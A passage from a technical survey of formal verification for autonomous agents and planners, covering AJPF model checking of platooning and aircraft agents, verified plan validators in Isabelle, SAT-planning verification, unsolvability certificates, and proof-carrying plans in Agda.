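Even the larger search covers only about two and a half states per second. Spin searched the Remote Agent model thousands of times faster. At each step in AJPF, the virtual machine executes a large amount of Java, including the interpreter, whereas a Promela model contains only what the modeller chose to include.

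The assumptions save time but can hide errors. The original cruise control overrode a driver who accelerated unsafely. When Dennis's group removed this override, the program failed the check with all combinations but still passed the one with assumptions, because the simulated driver in that check never did anything unsafe. Dennis proposes monitoring the assumptions while the car is running. In a motorway simulation, the monitor raised a warning when the driver broke one.

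### A platoon of vehicles

In a vehicle platoon, a person drives the lead vehicle and the others follow it automatically. To join in the middle, a car sends a request to the leader, which tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to open a gap. Once the gap exists, the leader sends its agreement, and the driver of the joining car changes lane manually. The car's agent then turns on automatic speed control and, when the car is close enough to the one in front, automatic steering.

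Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Formal verification of autonomous vehicle platooning*, wrote this agent in Gwendolen and checked it with AJPF. The same code controlled the vehicles in a driving simulator and in tests with outdoor rovers. One of the properties was that a car never starts to change lane if it never believes it has the leader's agreement. Slightly simplified, the formula is:

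□(G join ∧ ¬B agreement) → □¬A change_lane

On its own, this formula allows a car to change lane before it receives the agreement, provided the agreement comes later. The left-hand side is false for such a run, so the run satisfies the formula. The check catches the mistake only if the simulated leader can also stay silent forever, because then, in another run, the car makes the same early move and the agreement never comes. Kamali and colleagues also give a stronger formula, which says that the car does not change lane unless it has the agreement. This excludes the early move whatever the leader does later.

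The agent has 28 beliefs, 12 goals and 14 actions and messages, and AJPF generated 1,396 states and 2,361 transitions from it. The group could not feasibly supply every combination of inputs, so it wrote an environment that behaved like real vehicles and communication. Verification with this environment took around 20 minutes. The first version of *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) reported around 12 hours, and the conclusion of the 2017 paper still mentions 12 hours for some properties.

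The hand-written environment also hid a defect in the agent, which had no plans for a failed lane change. In the first version, the environment reported that the car had changed lane whenever the agent asked it to. AJPF checked the real agent program, but it could not reveal the defect because lane changes never failed in this environment. The group noticed the problem in the driving simulator, corrected the environment and then extended the agent.

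AJPF cannot measure time, and it was too slow to check several vehicles together, so the group used a model for questions about the whole platoon. They took the 1,396 states, removed everything internal to the agent, and merged equivalent states until 34 were left. An algorithm did most of this reduction, but the group built the final model, a timed automaton with 29 locations, by hand. The UPPAAL model checker took under three seconds to check a leader and three other vehicles, and confirmed, for example, that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. The guarantee about the platoon therefore relies on a hand-made model, although the guarantee about each agent's decisions does not.

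The agent was also close to the limit of what AJPF could handle. When the group added two procedures for delayed messages, AJPF could no longer verify any property. The verified version assumes reliable communication.

### The Rules of the Air

An aircraft's decisions are easier to specify than a car's in one respect, because pilots already have written rules. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues chose three from the British Rules of the Air. An aircraft must turn right when it meets another head-on, must make all turns to the left near an aerodrome unless told otherwise, and must not taxi without permission. They chose the first two partly because those rules can conflict.

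They wrote an agent with 36 plans in Gwendolen and checked the rules with AJPF, which took minutes or hours per rule. They had also written simpler models of the aircraft by hand for Spin and for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and checking these took milliseconds. To see whether AJPF would catch a realistic mistake, they removed collision avoidance's priority over navigation. The aircraft then began to turn right to avoid the other aircraft but turned back left to follow its route, and AJPF reported the violation.

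Next they made the agent more like an experienced pilot. If the other aircraft is visibly about to turn to its left, turning right makes a collision more likely, so the new agent also turns left. This breaks the rule as written, so they replaced the rule with three properties, covering the cases where the other pilot intends to turn left, intends to turn right, or has unknown intentions. The agent satisfied all three. They argue that it still complies with the Rules of the Air, since every pilot must interpret them with some judgement. That seems reasonable, but they changed the specification to fit the program, and a regulator would have to agree to the change.

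The rule about taxiing shows how easily a specification can go wrong. In the version for Spin, an aircraft that is taxiing must have clearance. The AJPF version printed in the paper has an extra "not", so it requires a taxiing aircraft *not* to believe that it has been given clearance. This may be only a misprint, but if AJPF did check that formula, the successful result is not evidence that the agent follows the intended rule.

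Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, used the same tools for a self-driving taxi. Their main property is that when the car cannot avoid a collision, the agent must choose an obstacle that would cause low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage. AJPF explored 25,465 states to verify this. The scenario had one ride and three obstacles at fixed positions on a grid, so the search was thorough for that layout but did not cover others.

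### Turning the program back into a model

AJPF normally rebuilds its graph of states for every property, which takes up nearly all of its running time. In *Two-Stage Agent Program Verification*, Dennis and colleagues changed AJPF to export the graph as a model for Spin or PRISM. Each state becomes a numbered label with a list of the propositions true in that state, and each transition becomes a jump to another label.

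They tested the export to Spin with an agent that assigns positions to four satellites, using six properties of increasing complexity:

| Property | AJPF alone | AJPF building the model | Spin, including compilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simplest) | 11 min 20 s | 11 min 17 s | 4 s |
| 5 | 22 min 14 s | 21 min 54 s | 16 s |
| 6 (most complex) | Failed | 22 min 3 s | 24 s |

Exporting the model to Spin saves almost no time for a single property, but it saves time when the model is reused for several. AJPF alone needed about 80 minutes for the first five properties. The model built for the sixth contains every proposition the others need, so building it once and running Spin six times should take about 23 minutes. Spin also succeeded in checking the sixth property, on which AJPF had run out of call-stack memory. Dennis and colleagues add that Spin's LTL implementation is more reliable than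 theirs because it has been used for decades.

Exporting the model to PRISM also makes it possible to calculate probabilities. In one example, a small aircraft has a radar that detects only 90% of approaching collisions. PRISM calculated a probability of 0.9 that the aircraft would always evade when a collision was perceptible. This required recording the probability of each random choice in the Java environment. Because of ordinary Java rounding, the exported model has 0.09999999999999998 in several places where it should have 0.1.

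Spin and PRISM check a model of the program, so using them arguably gives up AJPF's main advantage. Dennis and colleagues reply that AJPF had always checked properties on an automatically generated graph, so writing the graph to a file changes little. They concede that a regulator would have to approve a second tool. Unlike the Remote Agent's model, which was written by hand, this one is generated by a program that can produce it again in minutes whenever the code changes. The translation could still contain a mistake, but the same mistake would occur every time, making it easier to find than a slip in one of many hand-written models.

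### Beliefs and outcomes

The aircraft with the unreliable radar satisfies the AJPF property because its agent evades whenever it believes that a collision is coming. But it fails to evade one collision in ten, because in those cases the agent never forms the belief. An agent with no working radar would also satisfy the property.

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues accept and defend this limit. They argue that nobody can model the real world completely, so any proof that "nothing bad ever happens" depends on assumptions hidden in a model, where users may never see them. They prefer to prove that the agent never chooses something it believes to be unsafe, which is close to what people ask of a human pilot. They then include assumptions about the world in the theorem itself.

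They illustrate this with a robot searching a three-by-three grid for a person trapped under rubble. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees a person, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. To conclude that the robot actually finds the person, they added three assumptions: the sensors are correct, the motors are correct, and the person does not move. An automatic theorem prover then derived the conclusion. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the person could keep moving to squares the robot has already searched.

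This is a good way to make assumptions visible, but they may still be false. In a car, detecting an obstacle is often much harder than deciding to stop for it, and the method leaves detection to other software.

The trusted base also includes the virtual machine and the agent-language interpreter. AJPF executes the agent on its own virtual machine, and the vehicle executes it on an ordinary one, so the guarantee assumes that the two behave alike. Dennis and colleagues built their interpreter to make model checking fast, and acknowledge in the paper on exporting models that the standard interpreters for agent languages are often more efficient and more up to date. They compare the choice of interpreter to choosing between two C compilers, and recommend theirs where certification matters. A developer who verifies an agent with one interpreter and deploys it with another reintroduces the model-code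 gap. So does one who rewrites the agent in a language such as SPARK Ada, as Webster and colleagues point out, because the Gwendolen program is then only a model of the aircraft's software.

### A model checker on board

The checks described so far all take place before the vehicle sets off. In *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning*, Chandler, Porr and colleagues (2025) put a model checker inside the robot to choose its next action.

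A simple robot that reacts to one obstacle at a time can get stuck in a corner or a cul-de-sac because it plans only its next move. Their robot normally drives straight ahead, but when it meets an obstacle, it builds a small model of its immediate surroundings from laser scanner data. The model checker then finds a way past the obstacle by the usual method of negating the goal. Here, the checking runs while the robot is driving, on a low-powered computer and with no map prepared in advance.

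An earlier system tried this with Spin and a simulated car overtaking in traffic. Checking the model took about 20 milliseconds, but compiling it and passing messages between the programs brought the delay to around three seconds. Chandler and colleagues therefore wrote a much smaller model checker as part of the robot's own code, which removes the compilation step. They also keep each model small by including only nearby obstacles and discarding the model after use.

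Because the robot builds each model from current sensor data, the model cannot become outdated the way a hand-written environment can. But the robot can rely on the plan only if nothing else moves, the wheels do roughly what the software commands, and the scanner's errors stay within known bounds. The model checker is also part of the running program, and nobody has verified it mechanically, although Chandler and colleagues give informal proofs of two properties of their method. So far the robot only avoids obstacles and does not head for a destination. Chandler and colleagues suggest using a higher-level planner to add this ability.

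## Checking plans with a verified validator

Nobody has mechanically verified the model checker inside Chandler and colleagues' robot, and the same is true of most planners. Planners contain many optimisations, and proving all of them correct is rarely feasible. It takes less work to leave the planner unverified and check every plan it returns with a simpler program, called a validator. The validator rejects any invalid plan before anyone carries it out.

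Checking a plan takes far less work than finding one. For example, stacking ten blocks from the table into a single tower takes 18 actions. A planner may have to search among more than a hundred million reachable states to find those actions, while a validator only follows the plan through 19 states.

Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, compare this strategy with two others. Testing and code review are easy to start but always incomplete. Proving the planner itself correct gives the most trust, but it takes a lot of effort and usually produces a slower program. Checking results avoids most of that effort, provided the validator is correct.

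### VAL and INVAL

The usual validator is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox wrote in C++ and most planning competitions have used. It handles much more than Blocksworld, including actions that take time, fuel levels that change continuously, and events such as a bath overflowing. When a precondition fails, VAL can suggest how the state would have to change to satisfy it. Its web page, *VAL*, lists several rounds of bug fixes and includes a notice that the developers imply no warranty of reliability.

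In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (2018), Abdulaziz and Lammich argue that VAL's optimisations make it hard to see whether the code matches the meaning of PDDL. Patrik Haslum wrote another validator, INVAL, in Common Lisp to follow that meaning more closely, but it is much slower than VAL. Because INVAL is also a program, Haslum still had to express "valid plan" as something a computer can execute.

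Abdulaziz and Lammich wrote a short mathematical definition of a valid plan in Isabelle/HOL, wrote a separate, efficient program to check plans, and proved that the program implements the definition.

### The definition

A state is again a set of atoms. If an action deletes the atoms *del* and adds the atoms *add*, it changes the state s into

(s − del) ∪ add

Deletions come before additions, so an atom that an action both deletes and adds ends up true. A car that drives from the museum to the museum is therefore still at the museum afterwards. Abdulaziz and Lammich comment in their published Isabelle files, *Semantics of AI Planning Languages*, that there seems to be agreement on this order, although Hill and colleagues found that planners differ.

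A plan is a list of actions, and two rules define when it leads from a state s to a state s′:

- The empty plan leads from s to s′ if s = s′.
- A plan that starts with action α leads from s to s′ if s satisfies α's precondition and the rest of the plan leads from the state after α to s′.

A plan is valid if every action in it exists in the domain and has arguments of the right types, and if the plan leads from the initial state to a state that satisfies the goal. Suppose a planner omits the first action of the three-block plan, so the plan begins by putting b on c. That action requires `holding b`, which is not in the initial state, so the action cannot be applied and the plan is invalid.

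Preconditions may contain negations, such as "a is not on b". The definition gives these a meaning by adding to each state the negation of every atom that the state lacks. This is mathematically sound, but the definition cannot be executed as it stands because there are infinitely many possible names and so infinitely many negations to add.

### Testing the definition with theorems

The definition could be wrong, so Abdulaziz and Lammich checked it by proving several theorems that would probably be false if it contained a mistake. For preconditions without negation or equality, they proved that the infinitely many added negations make no difference, so ordinary STRIPS problems keep their usual meaning. They also proved that a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state, such as one that applies a predicate to an object of the wrong type.

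The most elaborate theorem follows Lifschitz's 1980s analysis of STRIPS, which described actions abstractly, as functions that turn one complete assignment of truth values into another. These functions must meet conditions such as keeping a true atom true unless the action deletes it. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that this abstract version can reproduce every plan their definition allows.

Someone still has to read these theorems and judge whether they state the right properties. The theorems also can't show what PDDL's designers meant where the language is unclear. Existing validators differ in how they handle types declared with a choice of supertypes, so Abdulaziz and Lammich left that feature out.

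### From the definition to a program

They turned the definition into a program by stepwise refinement, which means replacing a piece of mathematics with something closer to executable code, proving that the result is the same, and repeating this until a computer can run everything.

The program checks a precondition by looking up each of its atoms in the state and then working out whether the whole formula is true. This check replaces the infinite set of negations, and a lemma shows that both give the same answer as long as the state contains only atoms.

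The definition refers to all types reachable through the declared hierarchy, and the program finds them with a depth-first search that tracks visited types. Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that the search works even if the hierarchy contains a cycle, whereas INVAL runs forever on such a hierarchy when its type checker is on.

The proofs also let the validator skip a check. The definition requires every action in the plan to have well-formed effects, but the proofs show that this is always true if the domain is well formed and the action's arguments have the right types. In an ordinary program, leaving the check out would depend on the programmer's judgement.

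An Isabelle library then replaced the mathematical sets with red-black trees, search trees that stay fast as they grow. Last came code extraction, in which Isabelle's code generator automatically translated the refined definitions into Standard ML, an ordinary programming language. The resulting function, `check_plan`, takes a problem P and a plan π, and its correctness theorem is:

check_plan P π = Inr ⟷ wf_problem P ∧ valid_plan P π

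The checker returns `Inr ()` on success and an error message otherwise. By the theorem, it succeeds if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan is valid, so it can't accept a bad plan or reject a good one. The right-hand side of the theorem contains only the short definition, so a reader who accepts that definition doesn't need to study the searches and trees.

### Size, speed and crashes

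Abdulaziz and Lammich compared how many lines each tool needs to define the main concepts:

| Concept | VAL | INVAL | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying an action | 75 | 23 | 3 |
| When an action is possible | 67 | 69 | 15 |
| Well-formed action | 87 | 77 | 25 |
| Valid plan | 224 | 163 | 50 |

They call these figures only indicative, because the tools support different features. The Isabelle definitions also build on an existing library for propositional logic. Still, a person can read 50 lines closely in an afternoon.

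They then ran all three validators on competition problems from 27 domains, with plans from the planner Fast Downward. In 23 of the domains, neither VAL nor the verified validator needed more than 0.05 seconds for any plan. INVAL was slower in every domain. The longest times in four of the domains, in seconds, were:

| Domain | VAL | INVAL | Verified validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 0.048 | 0.360 | 0.024 |
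| Rover | 0.088 | 0.856 | 0.116 |
| Visitall | 0.528 | 50.992 | 1.304 |
| Nomystery | 0.628 | 49.916 | 4.992 |

The validator is unusually fast for verified software. For comparison, Abdulaziz and Lammich mention a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than Spin. They made their validator fast by repeatedly measuring where it spent its time, then changing the refinements and their proofs.

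VAL crashed on 111 of the problems, all in seven of the domains. It crashed on 13 of the 50 Nomystery problems, so its longest time there may leave out the hardest cases. A crash is less dangerous than a wrong answer because the user knows that VAL has not approved the plan.

### A wrong plan that VAL accepts

Outside the competition problems, they found an error of the dangerous kind. VAL can confuse two different atoms when it checks a precondition. Take a predicate P and four objects named O, OA, OB and AOB, and suppose the only atom in the initial state is

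(P O AOB)

Let P x y mean that clamp x is holding beam y. The action `lift` has the precondition (P OA OB), so clamp OA must be holding beam OB, and its effect is the goal, `lifted`. The plan consists of `lift` alone. The initial state does not contain (P OA OB), so under the closed-world assumption the precondition is false and the plan is invalid. But VAL treats (P O AOB) as satisfying the precondition, applies the effect, finds `lifted` in the final state and reports that the plan is valid. A crane following this plan would lift a beam that its clamp isn't holding.

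Both atoms become POAOB when the spaces are removed, which suggests that VAL joins the names before comparing them. In the Isabelle definition, an atom is a predicate with a list of arguments, and two atoms are equal only if the predicates and each pair of arguments match. A program that joined the names would not conform to this definition, so its refinement proof would fail.

Few engineers would choose these names, but software that generates names could produce such a collision. VAL also sometimes rejects a valid plan that contains an action without preconditions. None of the competition problems had revealed either error, despite years of use. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports similar problems in three proof checkers, with defects that could make them accept false results.

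### What users still have to trust

The correctness theorem covers only `check_plan`. The parser, which reads the PDDL files, and the command-line interface are handwritten and unverified. If the parser misreads a file, `check_plan` will correctly check the wrong problem. The parser caused one disagreement in the experiments, when the verified tool rejected a Woodworking problem with an empty list of objects. VAL and INVAL allow such a list, but the PDDL grammar that Abdulaziz and Lammich followed does not.

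The command-line interface is short, but it prints the verdict. Philipp describes a test in which someone swapped the success and failure exits of a verified checker for logic solvers. The altered program still passed verification and printed "verified" for everything it rejected. In response, Philipp extended the proof to cover the choice of exit.

The rest of the trusted base consists of Isabelle's kernel (the small part that checks proofs), its code generator, the Standard ML compiler and the hardware. A bug in Isabelle's much larger proof-finding tools can only cause the kernel to reject a proof. Nothing comparable checks the output of the code generator and compiler here, though many other projects use them.

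A correct verdict applies only to the plan and the domain description. If the modeller forgets to rule out stacking a block on itself, the two-step plan that puts b on b is valid for the goal `on b b`, and the verified validator must accept it. It must also accept a plan that passes through a dangerous state, unless the preconditions or the goal exclude that state. The validator removes the planner from the trusted base, but the model-world gap and the model-code gap remain.

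### Plans with durations

Real plans often need actions that take time and overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) extends the verified approach to such actions. Each action has conditions for its start, its end and the time in between. Two actions may not start or end at the same instant if one changes something that the other needs.

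By default, VAL treats events less than 0.01 time units apart as simultaneous. Suppose a lift's door finishes closing at time 3 and the lift starts moving at 3.005. Moving requires a closed door, so VAL would treat the two events as conflicting and reject the plan. Abdulaziz and Koller's validator calculates with exact fractions, so it treats the events as separate and accepts the plan.

Exact fractions remove rounding errors, but VAL's tolerance is also useful in practice because a real lift may not be able to keep to a gap of five thousandths of a second. Wang and Abdulaziz later put an optional minimum gap back into the definition.

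Abdulaziz and Koller tested their validator on domains from the 2014 planning competition, using plans from two planners. It agreed with VAL every time. It was consistently slower than VAL, but never took more than a second to check a plan.

### When the planner finds no plan

A validator can't detect when a planner wrongly reports that no plan exists, because it has no plan to check. Abdulaziz and Kurz found this error in Madagascar, a well-established planner that translates planning problems into Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of making a logical formula true.

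Such a planner first picks a maximum number of steps. It then writes a formula with one variable for each atom at each time and one for each action at each step. For Blocksworld, the formula would include

pickup b at step 0 → clear b at time 0

pickup b at step 0 → holding b at time 1

along with rules that an atom changes only if some action changes it. A SAT solver looks for values that make the whole formula true, and the planner reads the plan off them. If no such values exist, there is no plan within the limit.

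Abdulaziz and Kurz verified both the translation of a planning problem into a formula and the translation of a solution back into a plan. They proved that the formula has a solution whenever a short enough plan exists, and that every resulting plan is valid. When they compared their results with those of the planner Madagascar, they found at least 24 cases where Madagascar produced an unsolvable formula although a plan of the required length existed.

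The verified translation was about ten times slower than Madagascar's and often ran out of memory, because it builds the whole formula before writing any of it to a file. With 4 gigabytes of memory and 30 minutes per problem, the SAT solver found solutions for 233 Rover formulas from the verified translation and 270 from Madagascar's. In the Transport domain, the figures were 2 and 78. But when the verified translation did finish, the solver processed its formulas considerably faster than Madagascar's. The proofs take up about 17,500 lines, for 1,200 lines of generated code. A complete verified planner would also need a verified SAT solver and a proven upper limit on plan length, both of which already existed.

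### Certificates that no plan exists

The alternative to verifying the planner is to require certificates for its negative answers too. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced certificates that no plan exists in 2017. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) extended them to show that no lower-cost plan exists. The planner supplies a property of states and costs, with proofs that it is true at the start, that every action preserves it, and that it is false for any goal state reached at a lower cost than the plan found.

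For the three-block tower, suppose each action costs 1. A suitable property is

2·(on a b) + 2·(on b c) + (holding a) + (holding b) ≤ cost so far

where each atom counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. At the start, both sides are 0. Picking up a or b raises the left side by at most 1. Putting a on b raises it by 2 and lowers it by 1, because the hand lets go of a, and the same goes for putting b on c. No other action raises it by more than 1 either, while every action raises the right side by 1. In the goal state, the left side is at least 4, so no plan can cost less than 4, and the four-action plan is optimal. The same argument for ten blocks needs a formula with 18 terms, and nobody has to list a hundred million states.

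Dold and colleagues write their properties as sums like this one because a verified checker for such proofs already exists. They show how to make A*, a standard search algorithm, produce the certificates with modest overhead. A validator such as VAL still has to confirm that the plan works and calculate its cost. If the validator accepts a plan that doesn't work, the certificate proves only that no plan with a lower cost would have worked.

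Certificates of unsolvability can be exponentially long in the worst case, unless the complexity classes NP and PSPACE are equal, which most researchers believe they are not. Checking a certificate that long can take as long as the original search.

Wang and Abdulaziz tested their verified pipeline for temporal problems, which uses timed automata, on 397 unsolvable problems. Each tool had 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory per problem:

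| Tool | Problems proved unsolvable |
|---|---|
| nuXmv | 146 |
| TAMER (its better version) | 112 |
| OPTIC | 106 |
| Verified pipeline | 75 |
| UPPAAL | 66 |

The pipeline's result is respectable given that the other tools are unverified, but 68 of its 75 successes came from one domain. It solved none of 128 problems in a closely related domain where robots have larger batteries and can make more moves. Most of OPTIC's successes came from a simple test showing that no robot had enough charge to move, whereas the pipeline had to explore the states.

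The pipeline also relies on an unverified grounder, the program that replaces the variables in each action with actual objects. In ordinary planning, a grounder that omits an action may cause the planner to miss a plan. Here, if the problem can't be solved without that action, the pipeline would certify a solvable problem as unsolvable. Wang and Abdulaziz plan to verify the grounder.

The validator's Isabelle development has grown to about 43,000 lines. AI models wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that add support for numerical quantities, such as battery levels. Isabelle's kernel checks the AI-written proofs as strictly as human ones, but people still have to read the definitions to know what the AI has proved.

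## Plans as typed programs: proof-carrying plans in Agda

The verified validator is a separate program that reads a finished plan and accepts or rejects it. Other software then reads the plan again and carries it out. Schwaab and colleagues instead write the plan as a program in Agda, a programming language that is also a proof assistant. Agda checks every program before running it, and their definitions make this check fail unless the plan solves the planning problem.

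### Types and proofs

Most programming languages give each value a type, such as number or text. A type checker rejects programs that misuse values, for instance by dividing a number by a name. Functions have types too, but ordinary types specify little about what a function does. For example, a function that returns the first item of a list has the type "list in, item out", but it fails when the list is empty.

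A dependent type is a type that depends on a value, such as the length of a list. In Agda, a programmer can define a separate type for lists of each length and give a function the type "list of length n + 1 in, item out". An empty list has length 0, which is not n + 1 for any natural number n, so the type checker rejects any call that passes the function an empty list.

Types this precise can express mathematical statements. Under the Curry-Howard correspondence, which takes its name from two logicians, formulas are types and proofs are programs. A proof of "A and B" is a pair that contains a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. The function

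swap (x, y) = (y, x)

therefore proves that "A and B" implies "B and A". A false formula is a type with no values, which Agda users write as ⊥. In such a language, as Baston (2025), in *Agent-Based Logics in Dependent Type Theory*, explains, checking that a program is well typed corresponds to checking that a proof is valid. (Agda also insists that every function finishes, because an endless loop could otherwise have any type and would count as a proof of anything.)

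Some of these proofs are simple data. If `clear b` is the third item of a list, the Agda term `there (there (here refl))` proves that the list contains it. Each `there` skips one item, and `here refl` shows that the next item is `clear b`. Most of the proof that a plan works consists of list positions like this one.

### A planning problem as a type

Schwaab and colleagues describe a state as a list of atoms, each with a polarity. The entry `handEmpty`⁺ means that the hand is empty, and `onTable b`⁻ means that b is not on the table. An atom with no entry may be true or false, whereas in a world, their term for a set of true atoms, any missing atom is false.

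A state can therefore match many worlds. With three blocks, there are 19 atoms, and the initial state of the tower problem has entries for seven of them. The other 12 can each be true or false, so 2¹² = 4,096 worlds match this state, though most are physically impossible.

An action has a type made of two states, its preconditions and its effects:

pickup_from_table b : [handEmpty⁺, onTable b⁺, clear b⁺] ⇝ [handEmpty⁻, onTable b⁻, holding b⁺]

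The planning domain Γ is a collection of such actions. The planning problem is also a type, P ⇝ Q, where P is the initial state and Q is the goal. A plan is a sequence of actions that ends with `halt`, and it solves the problem if it has the type P ⇝ Q.

Simply chaining the types of the actions together doesn't work, for two reasons. The effects of picking up b leave out block c, although c is still on the table afterwards. The action also needs only three facts, while the state before it contains seven. Schwaab and colleagues therefore define two operations on states:

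- The override M ⊔ N removes from M every entry for an atom that appears in N, and then adds the entries of N. This is the STRIPS assumption, because everything that N leaves out keeps its old value.
- The subtyping relation N <: M holds if every entry of N is also in M. The state M may contain more.

Two typing rules are then enough.

**Halt.** If Q <: M, then Γ ⊢ halt : M ⇝ Q.

**Seq.** If P <: M, Γ contains the action α : P ⇝ N, and Γ ⊢ f : M ⊔ N ⇝ Q, then Γ ⊢ α; f : M ⇝ Q.

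The Halt rule allows a plan to stop once the current state M includes everything in the goal. The Seq rule allows a plan to begin with α if the current state includes α's preconditions and the rest of the plan, f, leads to the goal from the state that α produces.

### Building the tower

The plan for the three-block tower is to pick up b, put b on c, pick up a, put a on b, and halt. Applying Seq four times gives these states:

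| After | Atoms with + | Atoms with − |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `handEmpty`; `onTable` a, b, c; `clear` a, b, c | None |
| Pick up b | `holding b`; `onTable` a, c; `clear` a, b, c | `handEmpty`; `onTable b` |
| Put b on c | `handEmpty`; `on b c`; `onTable` a, c; `clear` a, b | `holding b`; `onTable b`; `clear c` |
| Pick up a | `holding a`; `on b c`; `onTable c`; `clear` a, b | `handEmpty`; `holding b`; `onTable` a, b; `clear c` |
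| Put a on b | `handEmpty`; `on a b`; `on b c`; `onTable c`; `clear a` | `holding` a, b; `onTable` a, b; `clear` b, c |

Each step of the proof has to show that the action's preconditions are in the current state. For the first action, the proof locates `clear b` third in the initial list, `onTable b` sixth and `handEmpty` first. The Halt rule accepts the last state because its 11 entries include the goal's two, `on a b`⁺ and `on b c`⁺.

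If the plan began by putting b on c, the proof would need to give the position of `holding b`⁺ in the initial state. The initial state doesn't contain `holding b`⁺, so the type checker would reject any attempted proof.

### Running a checked plan

To execute the plan, Schwaab and colleagues use an action handler, a function that takes an action and a world and returns the next world. An evaluator applies the handler to each action of the plan in turn. Their standard handler adds every atom marked + in the action's effects and removes every atom marked −. Given the seven initial atoms, the evaluator returns a world of five: `handEmpty`, `on a b`, `on b c`, `clear a` and `onTable c`.

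The soundness theorem connects the types to this execution. Let ⟦f⟧ be the evaluator running plan f with the handler σ:

If Γ ⊢ f : P ⇝ Q, the world w satisfies P, and σ is well-formed, then ⟦f⟧ w satisfies Q.

A handler is well-formed if it does what the domain describes. Whenever a world matches a state M that includes the preconditions of an action with effects N, the world the handler returns must match M ⊔ N.

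The proof goes through the plan one rule at a time. If the plan is `halt`, the world stays unchanged, and the Halt rule ensures that the current state includes the goal. If the plan starts with an action, a well-formed handler produces a world that matches the next state, and the same argument applies to the rest of the plan. Agda has checked the proof, which covers plans of any length in any domain.

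### An action that contradicts itself

In an appendix, Schwaab and colleagues build a domain with one atom, `handEmpty`, and one action, `naughty`. The action has no preconditions, and its effects are [`handEmpty`⁻, `handEmpty`⁺]. The plan "`naughty`; `halt`" type-checks for the goal `handEmpty` ∧ ¬`handEmpty`, which no world can satisfy.

This doesn't contradict the soundness theorem, because the theorem requires a well-formed handler and this domain cannot have one. But it means a plan can pass the type check and still be worthless.

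The paper's formulas and code treat these effects differently. The formula for the standard handler processes the list from left to right, so it removes `handEmpty`, then adds it, and ends with the hand empty. The Agda function processes the first entry last. Starting from an empty world, it adds `handEmpty`, then removes it, and ends with the hand not empty. The override operator has a similar discrepancy. In the formula, the later entry replaces the earlier one, which would make the plan fail the type check, whereas the Agda proof uses a state that contains both. These differences don't matter when effects are consistent.

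To prove that their standard handler is well-formed, Schwaab and colleagues therefore assume that no state contains the same atom with both polarities, and they add this assumption to Agda as an axiom. The effects of `naughty` form a state that does contain an atom with both polarities, so the axiom and the domain together prove ⊥. Anything follows from ⊥, including that an empty plan builds the tower.

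The problem extends beyond one odd action because the axiom, as the appendix uses it, applies to any list of atoms with polarities. A handwritten contradictory list would also prove ⊥. The soundness theorem does not use the axiom, but the guarantee for the standard handler does. Schwaab and colleagues conclude that any practical version must enforce consistency, either by checking each state or by storing states in a form that can hold only one polarity per atom.

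### Hoare triples and the frame rule

A year later, Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick replaced the two typing rules with a logic that enforces consistency. Its statements resemble Hoare triples, a standard notation for reasoning about programs that gives a condition before the program runs and a condition after it. They write

Γ ⊢ {P} ⇝ {Q} | f

to mean that plan f leads from state P to state Q. All the rules work only with valid states, in which no atom has both polarities. If a plan drives a car from the museum to the museum, its effects contain a contradiction, and the user gets a type error at that action. Abdulaziz and Lammich's verified validator accepts the same step, because it applies deletions first. Two tools with machine-checked proofs can thus disagree about a plan because their authors started from different definitions.

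The logic also handles unchanged facts in a new way. An action's triple contains only the atoms that the action uses or changes. The frame rule lets the user add another atom to both sides if it appears on neither. The triple for picking up `a` doesn't include `onTable b`, so one use of the rule adds the fact that `b` is on the table before and after the action.

The frame rule applies only to single actions, and Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick show why with an example. Suppose one action needs `clear a`, makes it false and makes `clear b` true, and the next action makes `clear a` true again. The triple for the two actions together can have `clear a` as both precondition and postcondition, with no entry for b. If the frame rule worked on whole plans, a user could add "b is not clear" to both sides and prove that b is still not clear at the end, although the first action made it clear.

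The 2019 system required every proof to be written by hand. The 2020 system includes a Lisp script that translates the PDDL domain and problem into Agda and then generates the proof for a given plan. Errors in generating the proof are harmless because Agda would reject a faulty proof, but an error in translating the domain is more serious because Agda would then check the plan against the wrong actions.

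They tested the system on one plan from each of four standard domains, using an ordinary desktop processor:

| Domain | Actions in plan | Generating the proof | Type-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 10 | 0.03 s | 10.33 s |
| Logistics | 24 | 0.07 s | 28.86 s |
| Satellite | 9 | 0.03 s | 15.66 s |
| Mprime | 11 | 0.09 s | 42.02 s |

These times are long for such short plans. In most of its domains, Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator checked every plan within 0.05 seconds, though the plans and computers were different. The frame rule probably takes up most of the time. Of the 887 rules in the Logistics proof, 838 are frame rules, because the script carries every unaffected atom through every action. Hill, Komendantskaya and Petrick attribute the extra rules to the script rather than the method, and point out that without them the proof would grow in proportion to the plan. That seems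 plausible, but four plans are too few to show how the system would perform on large problems.

Finally, Agda's existing tools translated the checked plans into Haskell, an ordinary programming language, or compiled them into executable files. The Blocksworld, Logistics and Satellite programs each ran in 0.02 seconds.

### Fuel and fairness

A planner can take into account only what PDDL can express and what is known at planning time. *Actions You Can Handle* (Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2021) adds further requirements to the action handler, so neither the domain nor the planner has to change. Its example is a taxi company with three taxis and a plan of three trips.

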